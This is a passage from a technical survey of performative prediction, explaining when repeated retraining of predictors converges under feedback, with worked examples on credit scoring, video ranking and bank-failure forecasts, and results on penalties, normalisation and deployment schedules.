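Without strong convexity, retraining can cycle forever however weak the feedback is. Let θ lie between −1 and 1, let the outcome be y = εθ, and let the loss be βyθ, which is a straight line in θ for a fixed outcome. If the trainer deploys any positive θ, the outcome is positive, so the loss rises with θ and the best new predictor is −1. Deploying −1 makes the outcome negative, so the loss falls with θ and the best new predictor is 1. This happens even with ε = 0.001, because a line with any slope has its lowest point at one end. The only stable predictor is 0, but retraining may move away even from there, because every predictor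 has the same loss when 0 is deployed.

Adding a curvature term, (γ/2)θ², to the loss can stop the cycle. The best response to θ becomes −(εβ/γ)θ, provided this lies between −1 and 1. Each round then multiplies θ by −ρ, where ρ = εβ/γ, so θ converges to 0 whenever ρ is below 1.

The same problem arises in a pricing example from ICLR Blogposts' *Performative Prediction made practical*. A retailer sets a price up to 5 above or below a baseline, and demand falls linearly as the price rises. For a given level of demand, revenue is proportional to price, so the loss is again linear. Suppose average demand is 4 − θ, where θ is the deviation from the baseline. A retailer who sees positive demand and treats it as fixed raises the price to +5. Demand there is −1 (the model allows negative demand), so the retailer next sets the price to −5 and keeps switching between the two. Small gradient steps do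 converge, to θ = 4. Demand is zero at that price, so the retailer earns nothing, but the price is stable because no other price would earn more if demand stayed at zero.

If the loss isn't smooth, a kink in it can keep retraining from converging even when feedback is weak. Suppose again that the outcome is y = εθ, and that the loss is a large constant times max(yθ, −1), plus a gentle parabola with its minimum at θ = 1. The first term decreases until yθ reaches −1 and is flat beyond that, so the best response is at the kink, where θ = −1/y. With ε = 0.01, a predictor of 2 produces an outcome of 0.02, to which the best response is −50. A predictor of −50 produces an outcome of −0.5, to which the best response is 2, so retraining cycles between the two. Weaker feedback makes the cycle wider, because a smaller outcome moves the kink further out.

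The loop θ_next = a + bθ is an example of the last case, in which all three numbers are finite but ρ is 1 or more. It cycles endlessly at b = −1, and its forecasts diverge at b = 1.5.

Perdomo and colleagues call their conditions necessary and sufficient. They are necessary only in the sense that no rule based on ε, β and γ alone can guarantee convergence for a larger ρ, because retraining fails to converge in some worlds with that ρ. It still converges in many others, and telling the two apart takes more information than those three numbers.

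### A test for a single probability

For a single forecast, the slope of the response helps determine whether retraining converges. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson consider an AI system whose reported probability p for a yes-or-no event affects whether the event happens. Let f(p) be the probability of the event once p is public. If the system is scored by a strictly proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score only for reporting the true probability, then retraining replaces p with f(p).

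Close to a stable forecast p*, the response is nearly a straight line:

f(p) − p* ≈ f′(p*) · (p − p*).

Each round therefore multiplies the gap by roughly f′(p*), the slope of f at the stable forecast. Nearby forecasts converge if the slope is between −1 and 1 and move away if it is outside that range. If the slope is exactly 1 or −1, the straight line does not settle the matter and the finer shape of f does. (For an event with several possible outcomes, a matrix of slopes takes the place of f′, and nearby forecasts converge if all its eigenvalues have absolute value below 1.)

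As an illustration, suppose that depositors hear a forecast probability p that their bank will fail, and that the bank then fails with probability f(p) = 1/(1 + e^(−8(p − 0.5))). This is an S-shaped curve. Hardly anyone withdraws money after a low forecast, nearly everyone does after a high one, and the change is steepest in the middle. The curve meets the diagonal three times:

| Stable forecast | Slope of f there | Nearby forecasts |
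|---|---|---|
| 0.021 | 0.17 | converge |
| 0.5 | 2 | move away |
| 0.979 | 0.17 | converge |

A forecaster who starts at 0.45 moves to 0.401, 0.312, 0.182, 0.073, 0.032 and then 0.023. Under squared loss, ρ is the steepest slope of the curve, which is 2, so the theorem guarantees neither convergence nor a unique limit. Retraining still converges from every starting point, but the limit is not unique, because what happens to the bank depends on which side of 0.5 the first forecast was.

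The slope test has the opposite weakness, because it covers only forecasts that are already close to the stable one. Suppose the outcome is 0.5 for forecasts between 0.45 and 0.55, 0 for forecasts above 0.6, and 1 for forecasts below 0.4, with straight lines joining these pieces. The slope at the stable forecast of 0.5 is zero, the best possible value. A forecaster who starts at 0.52 is right from the next round on, but one who starts at 0.7 then alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

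### The credit simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested their theorem on a simulated lender. They used the records of 18,357 people from a public credit-scoring dataset, about 45% of whom had defaulted. Each record has ten features, such as monthly income, rescaled to mean zero and variance one. Applicants can manipulate three of them: how much of their available credit they use, how many credit lines they have open, and how many real estate loans they have.

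The lender uses logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability of default, with a penalty that discourages large weights. Applicants know the weights and change the three features to lower their predicted risk, which does not affect whether they default. The effort this takes grows with the square of the change, so every applicant's best response is to lower each of these features by ε times its weight. A larger ε means that features are easier to manipulate. ε also bounds the sensitivity of the distribution map, because changing the weights by some amount moves everybody's features by at most ε times that amount.

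The strong convexity γ is 1000/18,357, or about 0.054, and β is at least 2. The theorem therefore requires ε to be below about 0.027. Of the values tested, which ranged from 0.01 to at least 80, only 0.01 met this condition. At ε = 80, ρ is above 2,900.

Retraining converged within a few rounds for the smaller sensitivities, including some that violated the condition, and failed to converge for the largest. The researchers also ran a version with only two features, both open to manipulation, to see how the weights moved. The weights settled close to the optimal predictor when ε was small and oscillated when it was large. When the lender took gradient steps instead, no value of ε met the stricter condition for that method, but it still converged for the small values.

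The proof is correct, but the condition and the outcome differ because the bound multiplies three worst cases as if they all happened together, at the same predictor and in the same direction, which they rarely do. In this simulation γ is especially conservative because it counts only the curvature of the penalty. The logistic loss also has curvature, but it almost vanishes when predictions are close to 0 or 1, so a guarantee for every possible predictor has to leave it out. When predictions are near one half, the loss adds a curvature of about a quarter along any one of the rescaled features, more than four times the penalty's contribution.

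A value of ρ below 1 therefore guarantees that retraining converges, but a value above 1 is only weak evidence that it won't. A trainer can learn more about a particular loop by measuring how much the weights change at each retraining. Successive changes of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 are halving each round, which suggests convergence whatever the calculated ρ. If the changes grow, the loop is moving away from any stable predictor nearby.

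The simulation is a better test of the mathematics than of lending, because it uses data on real people but simulates their reactions. It assumes that every applicant knows the model's weights, faces the same costs and responds perfectly, and that nobody's chance of default depends on the loan.

### Measuring feedback in predictions

The theorem does not cover neural networks, because their loss is not convex in the parameters. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but none of the predictions. A network that has a best parameter setting therefore usually has many, whereas a strongly convex loss has only one minimum.

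However, the loss is usually convex in the predictions. Squared error, for example, is a parabola in the network's output, however the network computes it. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, used this convexity to prove a new version of the theorem. They treat two networks as close if their predictions are close on average over the original data. They also assume that the data depend only on the predictions, which is more realistic, since a loan applicant reacts to a score and never sees the parameters behind it.

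In exchange, Mofakhami and colleagues use a stricter measure of how far the data move, the χ² divergence. It compares how likely each data point is under two distributions, and it grows large if some points become much more common. It is infinite if the new data include points that were impossible under the old distribution. The result therefore does not cover the lender in the previous simulation, because different weights shift the same 18,357 people to different places.

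Let s be the sensitivity in this sense, so that the χ² divergence is at most s times the squared distance between the predictions. Let M be the steepest slope of the loss as the prediction changes, and let γ now be its least curvature in the prediction. A further constant C limits how rare any kind of person can become. If C is 2, every kind remains at least half as common as in the original data. The counterpart of ρ is then

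√(C·s) · M / γ.

If this ratio is below 1 and the average of any two permitted predictors is also permitted, retraining converges to a unique set of predictions at a geometric rate. As before, the proof uses M and s to bound the tilt, and γ to bound how far the tilt can move the best predictions. The parameters can still differ from round to round, as long as they give the same predictions.

Networks of a fixed size do not meet the averaging condition, since representing the average of two networks' predictions may require a larger network. Mofakhami and colleagues proved a weaker result for these networks under squared error. If the ratio is below 1/2, the predictions end up in a neighbourhood of the stable ones that shrinks as the network better approximates the ideal predictor.

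Keeping the earth mover's distance and changing only the way predictors are compared does not guarantee convergence, as a counterexample from Mofakhami and colleagues shows. Their predictor multiplies a feature x by w/ε, where w is between 1 and 3, and deploying it changes everybody's feature to x = εw. The loss is lowest when the prediction is 3.75, so retraining sets the new w to 3.75 divided by the old one. Starting from 1.5, w alternates between 2.5 and 1.5. A smaller ε makes the feature move less, but it also makes the predictor proportionally steeper, so the predictions change just as much.

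### A lender that turns people away

To test the theorem, Mofakhami and colleagues used the same credit data but changed how applicants react. The lender rejects each applicant with a probability equal to the predicted risk plus a constant δ, and the network's predictions range from 0 to 1 − δ. A rejected applicant returns with new values for the features that are easy to change, copied from another person chosen at random. Some people similarly reword social media posts that a filter has blocked.

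In this world, s and C are both 1/δ, and the ratio under squared error is (1 − δ)/δ. The guarantee for networks applies only when twice this ratio is below 1, which requires δ to be above two thirds. The researchers trained a small network with six hidden units for δ = 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, for which the doubled ratio is 18, 3, 0.86 and 0.22. Retraining converged at 0.7 and 0.9, as the theorem guarantees. For 0.1 and 0.4, the theorem implies neither convergence nor failure to converge.

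The guarantee holds only in an unusual market. At δ = 0.7, the lender rejects even the safest applicant 70% of the time, and the network's prediction can only raise that rate towards 100%. Feedback is weak because rejection is largely random. A lender that approved most good applicants would have a small δ, and the theorem would not apply.

Khorsandi and colleagues narrowed the gap somewhat. They removed the constant C from the ratio by comparing predictions on the current data rather than the original data. In the resampling setting, their ratio grows roughly as δ^(−3/4) when δ is small, whereas the old one grew as 1/δ. They also proved that the new ratio cannot be improved for plain retraining, because some loops never converge when it exceeds 1.

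Retraining can still converge slightly past that limit if the trainer fits each new predictor to an even mixture of the last two datasets. When C is close to 1, this method converges for ratios up to about 1.155. In a credit simulation of the same kind, using two datasets instead of one nearly halved the jump in loss that followed each early deployment. Using more than two helped further, but each added dataset helped less.

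### When the best response is not unique

All of these results require the trainer to find the best predictor in every round. With a general non-convex loss, several predictors may tie for best, and no practical method is guaranteed to find one of them. Li and Wai therefore drop this requirement in *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss*. In each round, their trainer deploys the current predictor, draws a data point from the distribution that results, and updates the predictor with one gradient step.

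They also weaken the goal from stability to stationarity. A predictor is stationary if the expected gradient of the loss is zero on the data it induces, so no tiny change to the predictor would noticeably lower the loss on those data. For a strongly convex loss, stationarity is equivalent to stability. For a non-convex loss, a predictor further away may do much better on the same data, and the stationary predictor may even be at a local maximum of that loss.

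Convergence is harder to prove here than in ordinary training, where every step lowers the same loss function. In retraining, the loss function changes after each step as the data shift, and there may be no single function that all the steps lower. Li and Wai instead measure each step's progress on the current data and then account for the shift. Suppose the gradient has length g and the step size is η. A small enough step lowers the loss on the current data by at least ηg²/2. But it also moves the predictor by ηg, so the data move by up to εηg. This can raise the loss by up to Lεηg, where L is the most the loss can change per unit shift in the data. The step makes net progress as long as g is greater than 2Lε.

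By this argument, the squared gradient falls to a level proportional to ε² when gradients are exact. When each step uses a single random data point, noise also moves the predictor, and the level is proportional to ε. Deploying a new model only every several steps lowers this level again.

Unlike the earlier theorems, this one holds for any finite sensitivity, and stronger feedback only loosens the guarantee. But the theorem bounds the size of the gradient and does not imply that the predictors converge, so the model could keep drifting among nearly stationary settings and still satisfy the bound. If ε is large, the bound may be so loose that almost any predictor satisfies it.

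Experiments suggest that networks often do better than this. ICLR Blogposts report that when a two-layer network was trained by gradient steps on the credit data, with applicants manipulating their features, the gradient on the network's own data fell to zero. A trainer can monitor this gradient without knowing how people respond, since it requires only data collected under the current model. Once it reaches zero, further gradient steps leave the network unchanged, though full retraining might still move to a distant predictor with a lower loss.

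## How retraining can converge when feedback is strong

The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives no guarantee once the feedback ratio ρ reaches 1. Hardt proved in July 2026 that a modest change to the training rule, a penalty on large predictions, makes loops like θ_next = a + bθ converge for any positive b, however large. The limit is proportional to the part of the outcome that the predictor does not influence.

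### Dividing the feedback by a penalty

In Hardt's example of the video platform, let f(x) be the predicted watch time for video x, and suppose that the average watch time is

a·q(x) + b·f(x).

The first term is the stable signal, where q(x) is the video's quality, measured in minutes, and a is the weight of quality in the outcome. The second term is the feedback.

The trainer adds a penalty δf(x)² to the squared error. Write m for a video's average watch time under the current predictor. The new prediction for that video is the number c that minimises (c − m)² + δc². The slope, 2(c − m) + 2δc, is zero at c = m/(1 + δ), so retraining gives

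f_next(x) = (a·q(x) + b·f(x)) / (1 + δ).

The penalty divides both terms of f_next by 1 + δ. Setting f_next equal to f gives the resting point a·q(x)/(1 + δ − b), and each round multiplies the distance to it by a factor of b/(1 + δ). The loop therefore converges from every starting point if and only if |b| < 1 + δ. Setting δ = 2b keeps the factor below one half for any positive b.

The penalty determines whether the loop converges, while the stable signal only affects which predictions it converges to. With b = 1.5 and no penalty, the predictions diverge however large a is. With the penalty, the loop would converge even if a were zero, but to a prediction of zero for every video.

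A platform that promotes some videos also changes how often each one appears in its data. In Hardt's model this does no harm as long as no video disappears, because the trainer finds the best prediction for each video separately. The sensitivity ε in the older theorem includes these shifts, so some loops that fail the older condition still follow Hardt's formula. Hardt's result assumes that the model can fit every video's average exactly. A model that can't do this has to balance errors on one video against errors on another, and the best balance changes with how often each video appears.

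### Two videos

Suppose video A has a quality of 6 minutes, video B has a quality of 4 minutes, and a = 0.1. The platform starts by predicting 2 minutes for A and 8 for B, which ranks them in the wrong order.

| b | δ | Each round multiplies the gap by | Limits for A and B | A overtakes B in round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 6 and 4 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 and 0.36 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | none | never |
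| 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.2 and 0.8 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.24 and 0.16 | 5 |

The first row matches Hardt's illustration, in which the platform's display ranking accounts for 90% of a click and the item's quality for 10%. The predictions converge to the quality because a/(1 − b) = 1. Hardt contrasts this with earlier theories, which apply mainly to small effects. But if the mix of videos stays fixed, ρ is 0.9 here and the weak-feedback theorem already guarantees convergence. Hardt's addition in this row is the location of the limit. The older theorem does not cover the rows with b = 1.5.

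A penalty corrects the ranking sooner but makes the predictions wrong. In the second row, the platform ends up predicting 0.55 minutes for A while viewers watch for 1.09. The limit is a fixed point of penalised retraining but not a stable predictor, because doubling every prediction would fit the same data better.

The penalty also makes the ranking harder to detect in a finite sample. The two videos' average watch times end up 2 minutes apart without the penalty and 0.36 minutes apart with δ = 1. If individual watch times vary as much as before, the platform needs about 30 times as many views to tell which video is better.

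### Reading the feedback off two updates

A trainer who knows that the loop has this form need not wait for it to converge. The stable signal is the same in every round, so it cancels when one update is subtracted from the next:

second change = b/(1 + δ) × first change.

With b = 0.9 and no penalty, the predictions for A and B go from 2 and 8 to 2.4 and 7.6, then to 2.76 and 7.24. The changes shrink from 0.4 to 0.36, which gives b = 0.9. Taking the feedback out of the first new predictions leaves the stable signal, 2.4 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.6 for A and 7.6 − 0.9 × 8 = 0.4 for B. Dividing by 1 − b gives the stable predictor, 6 and 4. After two rounds the platform knows that A is better, twelve rounds before its own predictions would put A first. (With a penalty, the trainer multiplies the ratio of the changes and the new predictions by 1 + δ before doing the same sums.)

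At b = 1 the last step would divide by zero. As in the loop with a single forecast, no stable predictor exists, because outcomes always exceed predictions by the stable signal. Without a penalty the predictions grow forever, but they still end up in the right order, with A overtaking B in round 31.

When b is above 1, a stable predictor exists again, but it reverses the ranking. With b = 1.5, the same calculation gives −1.2 minutes for A and −0.8 for B, so A, the better video, comes last. A trainer should therefore skip the final division and rank by the recovered signal, which is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B.

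The method is fragile when b is close to 1, because dividing by a small number magnifies errors. A trainer who estimated b at 0.95 instead of 0.9 in the first example would get 10 minutes for A and 0 for B.

### When the feedback differs or drifts

Viewers may follow the platform's ranking more for some videos than for others. Hardt's formula then holds for each video with its own b, and penalised retraining converges if every |b| stays below 1 + δ by some fixed margin. But the limits may not rank the videos in the same order as their signals. If A has a signal of 0.6 and a b of 0.5, while B has 0.4 and 0.9, plain retraining converges to 1.2 for A and 4 for B. The worse video ranks higher because its viewers follow the ranking more. In this example, any penalty above 0.7 restores the right order, since a heavy penalty shrinks the effect of feedback until the videos differ mainly by their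 signals.

Drift affects the two-update method more than it affects convergence. Suppose that A's signal rises by 0.04 minutes between the two rounds for an outside reason, such as a holiday. A's second change is then 0.40 instead of 0.36, and the trainer concludes from A's data that b is 1 and that no stable predictor exists. Under penalised retraining, the effect of the starting point still fades as long as the feedback, divided by 1 + δ, stays below a fixed limit less than 1. If the signal and the feedback repeat in a regular cycle, the predictions settle into a matching cycle.

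Stability can also come from data that the predictor does not affect. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) let a share α of each round's data come from a source that does not react to the predictor, though it may drift. They proved that this share reduces the contraction factor from ρ to (1 − α)ρ. With ρ = 1.5 and 40% of the data unaffected, the factor is 0.9, which is below 1, so retraining is stable without an added penalty. The unaffected data dilute the feedback, whereas the stable signal in Hardt's model leaves b unchanged.

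If the outside source drifts, the stable predictor moves and retraining trails behind it. Lee and Zrnic bound the total extra loss, compared with the stable predictor of each round, by a constant times the initial distance plus the total distance that the stable predictor travels. Slow drift therefore adds little loss. When the source jumps unpredictably, the newest data predict the next round poorly and the bound is weak.

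### Predictions that affect one another

A prediction for one item can also change the outcome for another. Let the predictor be a list of numbers θ, and let retraining give

θ_next = s + Bθ,

where s is the stable signal and the matrix B holds the feedback coefficients. The entry in row i and column j is the effect of prediction j on outcome i. Squared loss leads to this rule when average outcomes are affine in the predictions. Hardt shows that logistic loss does too, if the predictor reports log-odds and the true log-odds are affine in the reported ones. The probabilities then respond along an S-shaped curve while the retraining rule stays affine.

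Each round multiplies the gap to the stable predictor by B, so after t rounds the gap is Bᵗ times the initial gap. A number λ is an eigenvalue of B if Bv = λv for some nonzero vector v. Retraining converges from every start exactly when all eigenvalues of B, including complex ones, have absolute value below 1. With a penalty, the threshold rises to 1 + δ. The rule holds from every start because an affine response has the same slope everywhere, whereas the slope test for a single probability applied only near a stable forecast.

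The contraction argument requires B to shorten every vector, which is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. For example, suppose B has rows (0, 2) and (0, 0), so the second prediction moves the first outcome with a coefficient of 2, and nothing moves the second outcome. B turns the vector (0, 1) into (2, 0), doubling its length, so ρ is 2. But B then turns (2, 0) into (0, 0). Both eigenvalues are zero, and retraining reaches the fixed point exactly within two rounds.

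With s = (1, 1), the stable predictor is (3, 1). A trainer who starts at (3, 2) moves first to (5, 1), which is twice as far from the stable predictor, and then to the stable predictor itself. An early increase in distance therefore does not prove that a loop with several predictions will diverge.

Retraining may no longer converge if influence runs in both directions. If the first prediction also moves the second outcome, with coefficient c, the matrix has rows (0, 2) and (c, 0), and its eigenvalues are plus and minus the square root of 2c. Retraining converges when the product of the coefficients around the circuit, here 2c, is less than 1 in absolute value, so it converges for c = 0.4 and diverges for c = 0.6.

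The trainer can work out B from several updates, just as it can work out b from two. With d parameters, it needs d + 1 retrainings, and the first d changes must point in independent directions. The eigenvalue rule also assumes that the parameters have no bounds. If they must stay in a box, finding a stable predictor is PPAD-complete, even when responses are affine.

### Keeping only the direction

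A platform that only ranks videos doesn't need the scale of its predictions. After each retraining, it can divide them all by their root mean square (the predictor's length), which keeps their order and gives the deployed predictor a length of 1. Hardt calls this normalisation and proves that it handles positive feedback of any strength without a penalty.

Let q also be scaled to length 1, let z be the deployed predictor, and let φ be the angle between z and q. The angle is zero when they point the same way and 180 degrees when they point in opposite directions. Retraining gives a·q + b·z, which the trainer then rescales. The proof shows that the angle shrinks when a is positive and b is nonnegative.

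1. Split z into a part along q, of size cos φ, and a part at right angles to q, of size sin φ. After retraining, the part along q is a + b cos φ and the other part is b sin φ. The signal adds only to the first.
2. Let r be the length of the retrained predictor and φ′ its angle to q. The half-angle formula tan(φ′/2) = sin φ′/(1 + cos φ′) gives tan(φ′/2) = b sin φ / (r + a + b cos φ).
3. A vector is at least as long as its component in any direction. The component of a·q + b·z along z is b + a cos φ, so r is at least that.
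4. The denominator is therefore at least (a + b)(1 + cos φ), and tan(φ′/2) is at most b/(a + b) times tan(φ/2).

After t rounds, tan(φ/2) is at most (b/(a + b))ᵗ times its starting value. With a = 0.1 and a start at right angles to the signal, this bound guarantees an angle under 10 degrees after 24 rounds if b = 0.9, after 38 if b = 1.5 and after 245 if b = 10. The only exception is a predictor that starts exactly opposite to the signal. Feedback can keep it there, but after any small deviation it moves away.

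The guarantee does not cover negative feedback. With a = 0.1 and b = −1.5, a platform that deploys the right ranking, q, gets 0.1q − 1.5q = −1.4q, which reverses the ranking. Deploying the reversed ranking, −q, gives 0.1q + 1.5q = 1.6q, so the ranking reverses every round. With a penalty of δ = 1, the same loop converges to a small positive multiple of q.

Normalisation can also fail if the feedback is stronger on something other than the signal. Hardt's more general theorem requires the feedback on every pattern unrelated to the signal to be weaker than the sum of a and the feedback on the signal. Suppose that a = 0.1, the feedback on quality is 0.5, and the feedback on lurid titles, which are unrelated to quality, is 0.9. The normalised predictor then settles about 76 degrees away from quality and ranks mostly by title, unless it starts with no weight on titles. Plain retraining does better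 here because both feedback coefficients are below 1, so the weight on titles shrinks by a tenth every round, whereas normalisation keeps scaling it back up.

### How large a penalty

The original paper by Perdomo and colleagues already used a penalty for losses that are convex but not strongly convex. The penalty pulls the parameters towards a fixed reference point, and they proved that retraining then converges to a predictor whose loss exceeds the optimum by at most a constant times √ε/(1 − ε). This works only for a sensitivity ε below 1, because their theorem also depends on how fast the gradient changes with the parameters, which a penalty increases. The version of the theorem without that condition needs only a penalty weight above εβ, so retraining can be made to converge at any finite sensitivity. That version doesn't give the same guarantee about the loss, because a heavier penalty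 pulls the limit further from the best predictor.

Setting δ = b in Hardt's loop reduces the limit a·q/(1 + δ − b) to a·q, the outcome that would occur if every prediction were zero. Cyffers, Mirrokni and Mondelli (2025), in *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning*, studied how closely a penalty can cancel feedback in a linear model where each feature's weight has its own feedback coefficient. They judged predictors on data generated with no predictor in use. For weak feedback, the best penalty is proportional to the average coefficient. It cancels the feedback completely only if the features are uncorrelated with equal variance and all the coefficients are equal.

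For example, if half the features have a coefficient of 0.1 and half 0.3, a penalty of 0.2 is slightly too strong for the first half and too weak for the second. With uncorrelated features, the remaining error is about 1% of the variance that the true weights explain, compared with 10% without a penalty. For self-negating feedback, the best penalty is negative, which makes the predictions larger. In Hardt's loop, retraining with δ = b converges only if b is above −1/2.

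Cyffers and colleagues tested this on housing prices and law students' grades, with simulated feedback coefficients averaging between 0 and 0.2. With 4,000 records per round, the best penalty rose as feedback increased, as predicted. With only 100 records per round on the law school data, the best penalty fell as feedback increased, because the penalty also served to control noise. These experiments support matching the penalty to the feedback when data are plentiful, but the feedback was too weak to test Hardt's claim about strong feedback.

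### What a penalty can remove

Anagnostides and colleagues warn that raising the penalty until ρ falls below 1 can be "destructive, potentially eliminating the meaningful equilibria". They give no example, but one is the earlier credit loop (a = −0.2, b = 1.5), which has stable forecasts at 0, 0.4 and 1.

If the bank adds a penalty θ², each new forecast is half the latest default rate. A forecast that starts at 1 moves to 0.5, 0.275, 0.106 and then 0, and every other start also leads to 0. If the bank instead uses (θ − 1)², which pulls forecasts towards 1, every start leads to 1. Retraining converges under both penalties, and each penalty eliminates two of the three stable forecasts. The borrowers are the same in both cases, so the bank's choice of penalty determines whether everyone defaults or nobody does.

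A penalty does not avoid the hardness results either. The hard problems that Anagnostides and colleagues constructed have ratios that exceed 1 by as much as 68 times the tolerance, so the penalty has to be about that large to force convergence. Retraining then converges quickly, but to a predictor that is stable for the penalised loss rather than the original one. Retraining from there without the penalty would move the predictor by δ times its own length (if it is not at the edge of the permitted set), which can be far more than the tolerance allows.

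Hardt's loop avoids this problem because it has at most one stable predictor, which is a multiple of the signal. The penalty changes only the multiple, which two updates can recover. For b above 1, the penalty replaces the equilibrium that ranks the videos backwards, so little of value is lost.

Hardt is therefore right about unbounded affine loops with the same feedback on every item, when the trainer needs only a ranking. The objection is right when bounds or a curved response create several stable predictors, or when the trainer needs the actual values. For example, a video platform can still rank videos if its predictions are a tenth of the true watch times, but a lender who sets interest rates from predicted default rates needs accurate predictions or a way to recover the scale.

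## Retraining that is gradual, delayed or noisy

A penalty on large predictions makes the retraining loop converge by moving the stable predictor. Slowing the loop does not move that predictor and affects only whether and how fast the loop reaches it. A trainer can slow the loop deliberately by taking small steps or reusing old data, and a population can slow it by reacting late. Small samples add noise, which some of the same methods can average out.

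### Moving part of the way

In the loop with a single forecast, a trainer who each round moves only a fraction η of the way to the best response multiplies the gap to the stable forecast by 1 − η(1 − b). With b = −1.5, where full retraining diverges, a half step (η = 0.5) multiplies the gap by −0.25. If a = 0.3 and the first forecast is 0, half steps give 0.150, 0.113, 0.122 and 0.120, approaching the stable forecast of 0.12. The forecasts converge for any η below 2/(1 − b), which is 0.8 here. With larger steps, the forecasts overshoot by more each round, and if the response is curved they can become chaotic.

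As in the credit loop, no step size helps if b is above 1, because every step then leads away from the stable forecast.

With several predictions, a partial step turns each eigenvalue λ of the feedback matrix B into 1 − η(1 − λ). A small enough η brings them all below 1 in absolute value exactly when every λ has a real part below 1. For example, if the first outcome rises by 2 per unit of the second prediction, and the second outcome falls by 0.6 per unit of the first, the eigenvalues are about ±1.1i and plain retraining spirals outwards. Half steps instead shrink the gap by about a quarter per round on average.

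A trainer can also take partial steps by adding a penalty to the loss. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, use (λ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖², which pulls the new predictor θ′ towards its predecessor θ. Under the loss ½(z − θ′)², this gives a partial step with η = 1/(1 + λ). The penalty vanishes when the predictor stops moving, so a stable predictor remains a resting point, whereas Hardt's penalty shifts the limit by pulling predictions towards zero.

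Khorsandi and colleagues proved that retraining with this pull multiplies distances by at most (εβ + λ)/(γ + λ). This bound is below 1 only when ρ is, and it is then larger than ρ, so the pull never improves the convergence guarantee. The bound covers feedback of either sign. With λ = 1 and β = γ = 1, it allows a factor of 1.25 when ρ = 1.5. The loop with b = 1.5 has that factor, while the loop with b = −1.5 has a factor of −0.25.

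### What gradient descent needs

Repeated gradient descent is the general form of a partial step, in which the trainer moves the parameters against the expected gradient by η times its length. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges if η is at most 2/(β + γ) and the sensitivity ε is below γ/((β + γ)(1 + 1.5ηβ)). When β = γ = 1, that means an ε below one half, whereas full retraining is safe up to 1. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, closed this gap. They showed that a suitable step size works whenever ρ is below 1, as long as the stable predictor is not on the edge of the permitted set. The argument compares the current predictor θ with the stable predictor θ*, a distance d away:

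1. On the data that θ* induces, the gradient at θ* is zero. By strong convexity, the gradient at θ therefore has a component of at least γd pointing directly away from θ*.
2. The data that θ induces differ from those by at most εd, which changes the gradient by at most βεd. The component pointing away from θ* is still at least (γ − εβ)d, which is positive when ρ is below 1.
3. A step against the gradient therefore heads at least partly towards θ*. The gradient is at most (1 + ε)βd long, so a short enough step cannot overshoot.
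4. Balancing progress against overshoot gives the step size η = (γ − εβ)/(2(1 + ε²)β²).

With β = γ = 1 and b = 0.5, this step size is 0.2 and each step multiplies the gap by 0.9. Reducing the gap to a hundredth of its initial size takes 44 steps, compared with 7 rounds of full retraining. The theorem guarantees this reduction only after 93 steps.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also proved that when ρ is 1 or more, no sequence of positive step sizes makes retraining converge in every world. Every such sequence fails in the loop with b = 1.5, but self-negating loops with the same ρ can still converge.

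### Deploying after every update or after many

A trainer who receives data points one at a time has to decide how often to deploy. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compared two schedules for stochastic gradient descent, which takes a gradient step on each data point. Greedy deployment releases the new predictor after every step. Lazy deployment takes many steps on data collected while one predictor stays deployed, then releases the next. In their example of an app that predicts trip times, a greedy trainer updates the app after each trip, while a lazy one observes traffic for several days before each update.

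Under greedy deployment, the expected squared distance to the stable predictor after k deployments is at most about a constant divided by (γ − εβ)²k. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent has the same 1/k rate, with γ in place of γ − εβ. When β = γ = 1, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.9 shrinks γ − εβ from 0.5 to 0.1, and the bound then requires 25 times as many deployments. (Farina and Perdomo later recovered the greedy bound from general results on online learning, but left open whether lazy deployment fits the same approach.)

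Lazy deployment approximates full retraining. If the trainer takes a number of steps proportional to k^α after the kth deployment and before the next, the starting squared distance is multiplied by about ρ² per deployment and the noise falls roughly as 1/k^α. The table gives orders of magnitude for an expected squared distance of 0.0001, ignoring constants.

| Schedule | Deployments | Data points |
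|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Lazy, α = 1 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| Lazy, α = 2 | 100 | 1 million |
| Lazy, α = 4 | 10 | 100,000 |

A lazy trainer can therefore avoid many deployments by using more data, which suits a company that has plenty of data but finds releases expensive. The last row is too optimistic when feedback is strong. At ρ = 0.9, full retraining with unlimited data can need 44 deployments to reduce the distance to a hundredth of its starting value, and a lazy trainer is not guaranteed to need fewer.

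Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compared the two schedules by simulating a forecast of an average that equals 10 + εθ, with ε set to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. Greedy deployment converged faster when feedback was weak, and lazy deployment converged faster when it was strong. In the credit simulation with ε = 100, far outside the range of the theorem, lazy deployment did much better, and its advantage grew with α. That result is harder to interpret because the greedy trainer's step size ignored the feedback.

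Under strong feedback, the advantage of lazy deployment depends on whether the feedback is positive or negative. The simulated average does not show this because its feedback is always positive. A greedy step closes a fraction η(1 − b) of the expected gap, which is 0.1η when b = 0.9 and 1.9η when b = −0.9. Full retraining shrinks the gap to 0.9 of its size in both cases. Strong feedback therefore slows a greedy trainer when it is self-fulfilling and speeds one up when it is self-negating. The trip-time example is self-negating, since a forecast of a quick trip attracts traffic that slows the trip.

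According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, Drusvyatskiy and Xiao proved that a range of classic methods, including clipped gradients, dual averaging and accelerated variants, converge to a stable predictor.

### A population that reacts slowly

The distribution map assumes that people react to the current predictor at once and forget all earlier ones. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace it with a transition rule Tr. If the data had distribution d in the last round and the trainer now deploys θ, the new distribution is

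d_next = Tr(d; θ).

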